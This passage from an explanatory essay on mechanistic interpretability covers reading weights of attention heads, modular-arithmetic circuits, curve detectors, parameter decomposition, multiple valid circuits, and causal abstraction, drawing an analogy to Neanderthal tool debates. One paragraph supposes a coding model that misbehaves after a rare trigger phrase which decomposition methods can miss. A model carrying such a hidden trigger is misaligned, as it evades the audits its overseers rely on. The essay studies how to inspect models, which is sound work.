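In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, the two tables describe nearly everything a head does, apart from the effect of position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a way to summarise it. They were most interested in copying, and used eigenvalues to look for it. An eigenvector of an OV table $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to that combination raises the scores of the same combination, which is roughly what copying is.

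A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see this. Let them be "cat", "cats" and "sky", in that order, with a column for each token the head attends to and a row for each score it changes:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column means that attending to "cat" raises the score of "cat" by 2 and of "cats" by 1. The eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1. The largest belongs to "cat" and "cats" together, since attending to either raises the other's score as well as its own. All three are positive, and the head does copy.

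Now compare a head that always promotes the next token in the list:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and the complex pair $-1 \pm 1.7i$. They add up to zero because the eigenvalues of any matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which are all zero here because no token affects its own score.

A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 had mostly positive eigenvalues, and the tables themselves also looked like copying. They warned that this isn't proof, and a third matrix shows why:

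$$P = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Positive eigenvalues show only that an attention head copies on average. A head with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1 can still lower the score of "cat" when it attends to "cat".

The same statistic gave a good test of the induction mechanism. If the account is right, an induction head needs positive eigenvalues both in its OV table, because it copies, and in the part of its QK calculation that passes through the previous-token head, because it looks for a match. In the two-layer model, every induction head was at the positive extreme on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked out those heads for their unusually strong connection to a previous-token head, but a strong connection can have either sign, so the test could still have failed.

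### An operation without its occasions

Suppose the head with table $M$ processes the text "cat sky". From "sky", it gives "cat" an attention score of 2 and "sky" itself a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds about 1.76 to the score of "cat", 0.88 to "cats" and 0.24 to "sky". If the two attention scores were swapped, the head would add 0.24, 0.12 and 1.76 instead, even though its OV table would be the same.

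With the QK table as well, we can tell which of these happens on a given text, but not whether it makes any difference. If the rest of the model makes "cat" and "sky" equally likely, the first result raises the probability of "cat" over "sky" from 50% to 82%. If "cat" was already at 99.9%, it rises to 99.98%, and removing the head would change almost nothing. How often each case occurs depends on the rest of the model and on the text it is given. A head that copies LaTeX commands may matter a great deal on physics papers and not at all on recipes.

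The tables can also contain real operations that nobody would call functions. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because one table connects "keep" to "in" and "at", the other connects it to "mind" and "bay", and neither records which preposition goes with which noun. The two wrong phrases are by-products of how attention works, but recognising them requires knowing English. Another head promoted "nes" when "K" followed an earlier "Israel", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues recommended typing puzzling entries into a search engine.

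### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known success at reading a whole algorithm from a network. The main network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer, learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right.

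The network does the sum with rotations. It places a number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. The coordinates of that point, $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$, are the Fourier features. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

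with a similar formula for the sine. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, and the cosine is 1, its highest possible value.

A single frequency would separate the right answer from the wrong ones only narrowly. With $k = 14$, an answer wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because the rotation comes almost full circle. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

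Some of the evidence for this account came straight from the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the embedding, and the network made significant use of five of them later in its computation. The matrix that maps the neurons to the output scores was almost entirely a sum of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

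Nanda and colleagues then ran the network on every possible pair. The predicted sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along those ten directions. Five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Deleting any key frequency made the predictions worse, while deleting all the other frequencies improved them. The fit was looser for individual neurons, since 79 of the 512 did not closely follow a single frequency.

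This is about as good as the evidence for an operation gets, and the choice of inputs can't have biased it, because there were no other inputs. But Nanda and colleagues knew that the task was modular addition, and they knew which row of the embedding stood for which number. (Even a known task doesn't settle the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings produce different mechanisms for the same sums.)

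Multiplication shows how much reading the weights depends on knowing the task. Earlier researchers trained similar networks to multiply modulo a prime, looked for waves in the embedding, and found every frequency at once, as if the network had learned something far messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) used the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues, but reordered the numbers before looking for waves.

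Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For instance, 9 is $3^2$, 27 is $3^3$, and their product, 243, wraps round to 17, which is $3^5$. Multiplying two numbers therefore means adding their exponents, so Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent. Sorting them this way revealed four clear frequencies in place of the noise. The embedding's concentration, measured from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.58, and the number of neurons with a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. Nguyen found the same mechanism with ten different primes and, at 113, in about 80% of training runs.

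Someone who didn't know that the network multiplied might still have noticed some structure in the embedding, because it effectively used only about 10 of 112 possible dimensions, regardless of how the numbers were ordered. But they would have had little reason to try this particular order.

### Building a curve detector by hand

The older work on curve detectors was on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and was not trained to find curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in one of its layers, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle.

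The researchers first studied the neurons' behaviour. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Strong responses nearly always went with curves, but they were rare, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's expected activity. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and in many of the patches they found faint curves that the labelling had missed. Since natural images rarely contain a clean curve, they also drew their own, which raised the neurons' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above average.

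The sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), bears on structure because it tests the researchers' hand-built version of the circuit. Shown the same drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and angles, though they did not handle colour and texture well.

A hand-made circuit is a good test of the claim that form fits function, because a vague or mistaken account of how lines combine into curves would probably have produced a network that didn't work. Replicas of the ivory baton similarly showed that a tool of that shape can make rope, but with the circuit, researchers could also measure the original at work and compare it with the copy. The hand-made circuit's failure on colour and texture means that the natural circuit does something the simple account leaves out. Neither result bears on what the classifier uses its curve detectors for.

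One oddity in the curve detectors resembles the grooves in the baton. They respond a little to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This might help the network detect fur, as well as clock faces and wheels, which have such lines. Cammarata and colleagues also suggested that it could be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector. Although they could see the structure, they couldn't choose between these explanations.

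In the next layer, a neuron that looked like an upward-facing curve detector also responded to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. With drawn curves alone, it would have looked like a faulty curve detector. The analysis also relied on pixels having a known meaning and position, and on these neurons being only a few layers away from them.

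### Making feed-forward layers readable

Feed-forward layers are harder to read than attention heads because, in most models, each neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to its input, so the weights into the neuron can't simply be multiplied by the weights out of it. One response is to train models without that function. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. It reports that these layers perform almost as well as the usual kind.

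The benefit is that any output of the layer becomes a sum over pairs of inputs, $x^\top Q x$, where the table $Q$ comes entirely from the weights. Eigenvectors again simplify the table:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern, and the layer's output depends only on how closely the input matches each pattern. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the patterns look like pen strokes. The two most important patterns for the digit 5 match its top bar at slightly different positions. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. When the researchers trained a network without adding noise to the images, they could see from the patterns that it relied on stray pixels near the edge. Without running the network, they used these patterns to design masks that made it misread digits.

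Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from a public interpretability challenge, in which the solver has to find the hidden rule a network uses to label images "true" or "false". Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, took the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs, and found one dominant pattern, a particular handwritten 1. The rule was to answer "true" for images similar to that 1 or to its photographic negative. One pattern covers both because the formula squares how closely an image matches it, so an exact opposite scores the same as a match.

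They describe this as extracting the algorithm "from the weights alone", and they did get the pattern without feeding the network any images. It helped that the inputs were pixels, so they could view a list of numbers as a picture, and that the outputs had names. Their method doesn't work on the network in the original challenge. The solution was also already public, so this was not a blind test.

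The method relies more on data in language models, because the features it explains come from sparse autoencoders, which have to be trained on activations. The weights can then be used to work out how a layer builds a feature. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the mood of the next word after a negation such as "not". Two patterns reproduced the activity of one of its output features with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but two patterns also gave correlations above 0.75 for most of the features they examined, including those in models with 12 and 16 layers.

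### Finding the parts

All this work assumes that a network's parts are the heads, neurons and layers its designers gave it. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about dividing organisms into traits could apply here, since heads might be a poor way to divide a network. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to discover the parts by splitting the weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original weights.

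Any matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, just as 10 is 7 + 3 and also 6 + 4. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) choose a split based on how the network uses the pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. Their method looks for pieces such that the network needs as few of them as possible at any point in a text. The rest must be removable in any combination, including those an optimiser picks to do the most damage.

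They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available to the method, about 10,000 did anything, and the model used an average of 205 at each position. When they gave the method between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. That is good evidence that the pieces reflect the network, because if they were artifacts of the method, their number would probably have grown when more were available.

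The reconstruction is still rough. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, but with only the pieces that the method marked as needed, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original reached after about a tenth of its training. A search for the most harmful removals did moderate damage after 20 steps and ruined the predictions after 160, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks might not be desirable.

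Their results suggest that heads are the wrong unit for some purposes. One head in the second layer looks like an ordinary previous-token head. But the pair of pieces most responsible for attention to recent tokens is spread across several heads in that layer, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention. Someone who studied only the previous-token head would have found a real operation but missed part of the mechanism that performs it.

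Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to measure from the weights how strongly two pieces interact, but they had to "cheat slightly" by using data to find whether each piece usually receives a positive or a negative signal. This sign can't be determined from the weights, because reversing both the direction a piece reads and the direction it writes leaves them unchanged. Without the sign, we can't tell whether two pieces usually raise attention or lower it.

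Two newer versions of the method reduce the computation it needs or extend it to larger models, and both rely more on information from outside the weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the pieces that process inputs of interest and leave everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with little effect on other text. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. One reason they give for tying pieces to features is that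 the same weights can be split into pieces in more than one way.

Networks can also be trained to be easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero, leaving few connections to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss, and disabling them severely damaged performance. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could find reliable rules for only a minority of the remaining weights in one such model.

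A sparse model is separate from the models people use, so studying it gives source-side evidence, as studying a replica does. The sparse-transformer researchers tried to narrow the gap by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that convert between their activations at each layer. This gives a reason to connect a circuit in one model to a mechanism in the other, but researchers still have to check each connection. The sparse-transformer researchers also chose the tasks before they looked for the circuits.

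### Did anyone use weights alone?

The function of some mechanisms can be read from weights alone, if that only means not running the network. Examples include Elhage and colleagues' tables for one-layer models, the digit patterns that Pearce and colleagues found, and Elhelo and Geva's tables of what each head promotes. But all of them started from inputs or outputs whose meaning someone had supplied, and Nguyen's network shows why the bare numbers can't be enough.

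The same weights can multiply modulo 113 or add modulo 112, depending on what the tokens stand for. Suppose each token in the network that multiplies modulo 113 is renamed from its number to the exponent that produces that number as a power of 3 modulo 113. The tokens for 9, 27 and 17 become 2, 3 and 5. Where the network multiplied 9 by 27 to get 17, it now adds 2 and 3 to get 5, with no change to its weights.

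Developers know what a language model's tokens stand for, so they have little trouble interpreting its input and output. For the layers in between, researchers rely on data to find features or to decide which parts of the weights belong together, so their choice of text affects what they can find. Suppose a coding model misbehaves after one rare phrase. The mechanism responsible is in the weights, but if the phrase never appears in the text used to decompose them, the network never needs that mechanism on that text, and the method would not separate it from the rest of the weights.

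## Can the same evidence support several functional readings?

The best description of a network's weights can change from multiplication to addition even though the weights stay the same. Archaeologists had a similar problem with Neanderthal tools. For decades, they largely agreed on what each layer of a cave contained but disagreed about why the layers differed.

### Five kinds of Neanderthal assemblage

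The Mousterian is the stone industry that archaeologists associate mainly with Neanderthals in Europe. In the 1950s, François Bordes listed about sixty types of Mousterian tool and counted how many of each type were in each layer of a site. The counts fell into five recurring kinds of assemblage (the set of objects from one layer). At Combe Grenal, a cave in southwestern France, different kinds alternated through dozens of layers. According to Gamble, Bordes attributed them to five Neanderthal cultural groups, or tribes.

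In 1966 Lewis and Sally Binford offered an explanation that Lewis Binford later thought premature. They used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which tool types became common or rare together, and interpreted each set as a kit for particular tasks. They argued that the same people left some tools at base camps, where they prepared food and made equipment, and others at places where they went to get animals or stone. Paul Mellars objected that they had ignored a trend over time.

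In the 1980s Harold Dibble questioned the types themselves. Sharpening one edge of a flake makes a single scraper. If someone later works the opposite edge, it becomes a double scraper, and with enough resharpening the two edges meet in a point. Bordes's list has separate types for these shapes, but they could be the same tool at three stages of resharpening.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
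|---|---|
| Different peoples (Bordes) | Each group's kind of assemblage recurs wherever the group lived, whatever it did there |
| Different tasks (the Binfords) | The kinds vary with the season, the prey or the type of site, and wear on the tools shows different jobs |
| Different periods (Mellars) | The kinds come in the same order at different sites |
| Different amounts of resharpening (Dibble) | Tools of the "later" types have lost more stone, and are commoner where people stayed long or had little fresh stone |

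The order of the layers was the easiest of these to check. Mellars found that where two of the kinds, Ferrassie and Quina, occur in the same cave, Ferrassie lies below Quina. That counts against the idea that separate peoples lived side by side throughout the period, but it doesn't explain why the tools changed. One people may have changed its habits, or a colder climate may have changed the work people did.

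Dibble's explanation depends on how much of each flake is missing. A flake keeps part of the surface that the hammer struck, called the platform, and a large platform usually means the flake started out large. Dibble found that the supposedly later types were small for their platforms, as expected if people had resharpened them more. Alain Turq and others replied that Quina toolmakers struck short, wide flakes in the first place, which would produce some of the same shapes with little resharpening.

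Wear is the most direct evidence of a tool's function. Sylvie Beyries and Patricia Anderson-Gerfaud examined French Mousterian tools under the microscope and found no close match between a tool's type and its use. Neanderthals had used tools of several types to work wood, for example. This counts against inferring a task from a list of tool types, although Neanderthals may still have done different things at different sites.

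The four explanations can also combine. A group that spent the winter in a cave, far from fresh stone, would have had particular tasks to do and would also have resharpened its tools more.

Archaeologists use the word *equifinality* when different processes produce the same trace. A layer full of pointed scrapers could come from a people's tradition, a task, a period or a shortage of stone, and the count alone is about equally likely under each. Factor analysis didn't help the Binfords tell these explanations apart, because tool types would become common together whether they were used for the same task, favoured by one people or stages of the same tool. But equifinality depends on what one measures, since two processes that leave the same counts may leave different platforms, wear or sequences of layers.

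### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also show equifinality, reaching the same result by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention that always weighted both inputs equally. Both got every sum right. They concluded that the first used Nanda and colleagues' rotation method, which they called the Clock, and that the second used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

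The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle. It then takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre that point lies on, instead of adding their angles, which requires multiplying coordinates.

An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 (modulo 12), and their halfway points all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each of the other totals has its own line. The method can't identify the total for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another.

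The two methods therefore give slightly different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides.

Two measurements can distinguish the methods when accuracy can't. The first is how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. The second is whether nudging the first number's vector affects a score in the same way as nudging the second's. The effects should match under the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but generally not under the Clock. Their similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network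 and 33% in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Across networks trained with attention partway between fixed and ordinary, the measurements switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more flexible. Some networks may have used both.

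Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole, including groups from two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In the supposed Clock, the signals entering a group formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had already argued that both designs carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, though they differ in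 detail.

This is a little like Dibble's argument that several types were really one tool, but it doesn't remove the original differences. Networks can share a shape in one layer while their later steps depend on distance to different degrees, and the final scores of the two original networks did differ in this way. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

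### One small network, 45,543 interpretations

The dispute over the Clock concerns different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether even a single network has only one explanation by the field's own criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

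In one study, researchers first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they searched for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Two ways to compute XOR are:

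- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" always give the same answer but compute different intermediate steps. When both inputs are true, for example, "A or B" is true, while both halves of the second formula are false. Méloux and colleagues found that both formulas perfectly fitted a network that computes this function. Across the two formulas, 159 ways of matching steps to groups of neurons passed a test that changed the neurons' activity and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted.

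Some of these competing readings come from the vocabulary analysts use. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who has to label it as a logic gate can set the threshold between 0 and 1, which makes it an "or" gate, or between 1 and 2, which makes it an "and" gate. Both labels fit, but "it adds its inputs" describes the operation better than either.

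The task also has only four cases on which to test an explanation, because its two inputs are each true or false. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four functions. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

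### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can search for several that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

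Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. The circuits from 20 searches averaged over 99% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 connections in common. Eight other tests gave similar results.

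Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to do a task, and that the alternatives are already active in normal use. The first conclusion is well supported if "valid" means that the circuit can do the task by itself. The second has weaker support, because choosing which connections to keep is itself a kind of training. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020) by finding subnetworks that classified images well inside networks whose weights were still random. Setting 96% of GPT-2's connections to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

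The second circuit does not simply take over when the first is removed. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give. This drop is not surprising, because the search favoured circuits whose removal would cause it.

The smallest circuit had three connections, running from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, and was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, which Chen and colleagues count as evidence that no component is indispensable. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, and searches that excluded all three succeeded only when the researchers split the task by the order of the names. The results better fit the weaker claim that no single connection is essential but some combinations matter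 a great deal.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different structures can work the same way. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, a family of open language models, and varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, which could suggest that the models had a special mechanism for them. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

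Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests could detect a real difference. The same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function in small transformers that used separate components for copying from the prompt and for recalling a memorised answer. They regard the connections specific to one group of words as by-products of the search method, like Gould and Lewontin's spandrels. They would have missed this with the more common way of testing a circuit, which keeps every outgoing connection from any part the circuit includes. Keeping those connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

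Differences between circuits are not always superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that such studies report, in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of workable circuits therefore varies with the task, the model and the individual question.

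### Matching an algorithm to a network

The test that both XOR formulas passed comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. An algorithm abstracts a network if each of its steps corresponds to something in the network, and changing that thing has the same effect as changing the step.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for completing this sentence first records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. Here it records "second" and outputs "Juana". Replacing that record with "first", taken from another sentence, makes the algorithm output "Kristi". To test whether a network works this way, researchers use activation patching to swap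 in the activations thought to hold the record from the other sentence, and check whether the network's answer also changes to "Kristi". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The record might not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map* to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap a few values in those coordinates, then convert everything back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if it can be any reversible function.

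"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma: Is Causal Abstraction Enough for Mechanistic Interpretability?" proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can be set to produce any desired output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify the exact inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after some of its variables are swapped for their values on another input, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The analyst then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

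The experiments extended beyond the theorem to networks that couldn't do the task. In Pythia models with random weights, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the test with names, although these models had learned nothing about names or giving. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

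An archaeologist would have the same problem if each object could have a different meaning in each place it was found, because the finds from any house floor would then fit any ritual.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps did not fit the untrained Pythia model nearly as well, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some networks store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so even they may partly learn the task.

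*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides some evidence that linear comparisons can detect real differences. Its method estimates whether two models work in the same way without first explaining how either one works. It makes variants of each model by altering parts outside the relevant circuit, then checks whether a variant's original model can be identified from the variant's activations. A score near 1 means that the original model can't be identified this way.

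Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high, pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. On the task with names, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method still requires someone to identify the circuit first, so in a language model its results are subject to the uncertainty about which circuit is the right one.

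Preferring simpler explanations also helps narrow the options, particularly if a complex map counts against an explanation, but it rarely leaves just one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out an explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where the smallest circuit is misleading. Two parts of a network each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Either part alone is enough to produce the correct output, so there are two equally small circuits, and each leaves out half of the mechanism. Switching off one part at a time in the whole network shows that neither is the entire mechanism, because the other part still produces the output.

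Testing the maps on new examples did the most to expose the empty fits. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than how the network identifies the giver. Archaeologists can similarly define a signature at one set of sites and test it at others. But flexible maps often did well on new examples that resembled the old ones, so the new examples have to differ in a way that matters to the claim.

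A more fundamental reply is that there is a correct explanation, even if others also pass the usual tests. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that explanations should be judged against the network's own computation, and that a faithful one must match it at each step, not only in its output. This would rule out a circuit that gets the right answers through different steps. But comparing an explanation's steps with a layer's activations requires a map between them, so the problem of choosing a map arises again.

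Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. They recommend explanatory pluralism, in which researchers combine several models suited to different purposes. This is sensible when the accounts answer different questions. Researchers can describe the Clock and the Pizza as one abstract algorithm and also describe how their scores differ, just as they can describe both a scraper's task and its history of resharpening. Pluralism doesn't reconcile the XOR formulas, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of detail the same.

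How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Either of Chen's two large circuits is enough to predict which name GPT-2 will choose in sentences like the ones tested. But suppose a company examines one circuit in a model that screens job applications, finds no connection that carries the applicant's age, and announces that the model ignores age. If another circuit can produce the same decisions using age, the model may still rely on it.

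## What do interventions add, and where do they mislead?

The company could check more directly by changing the age on an application and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, activation patching between the two versions can help locate where age matters. But even if patching one part changes the decision, the company still wouldn't know what that part does with the age. Patching one part at a time might also have no effect when the model does use age, because a second part might carry the same information.

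Both problems came up in the best-known study of a circuit in a language model. It examined how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, performs indirect object identification, the test with John and Mary. Researchers still use this model and task as a test bed, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the score of the right name (Mary) minus the score of the wrong one (John). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

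They removed an attention head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This deletes any information about which name occurs twice, but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next. Setting the output to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output.

They also used *path patching*, which replaces a head's activity only along chosen routes. For example, they could change what a head contributed directly to the output while the other heads still received its original activity. They first found the heads that affected the output directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input. The resulting account has three steps:

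1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, supply the same information by a longer route.
2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S is for "subject") pick up this record and make the next group of heads attend less to "John".
3. The *name mover heads* therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to.

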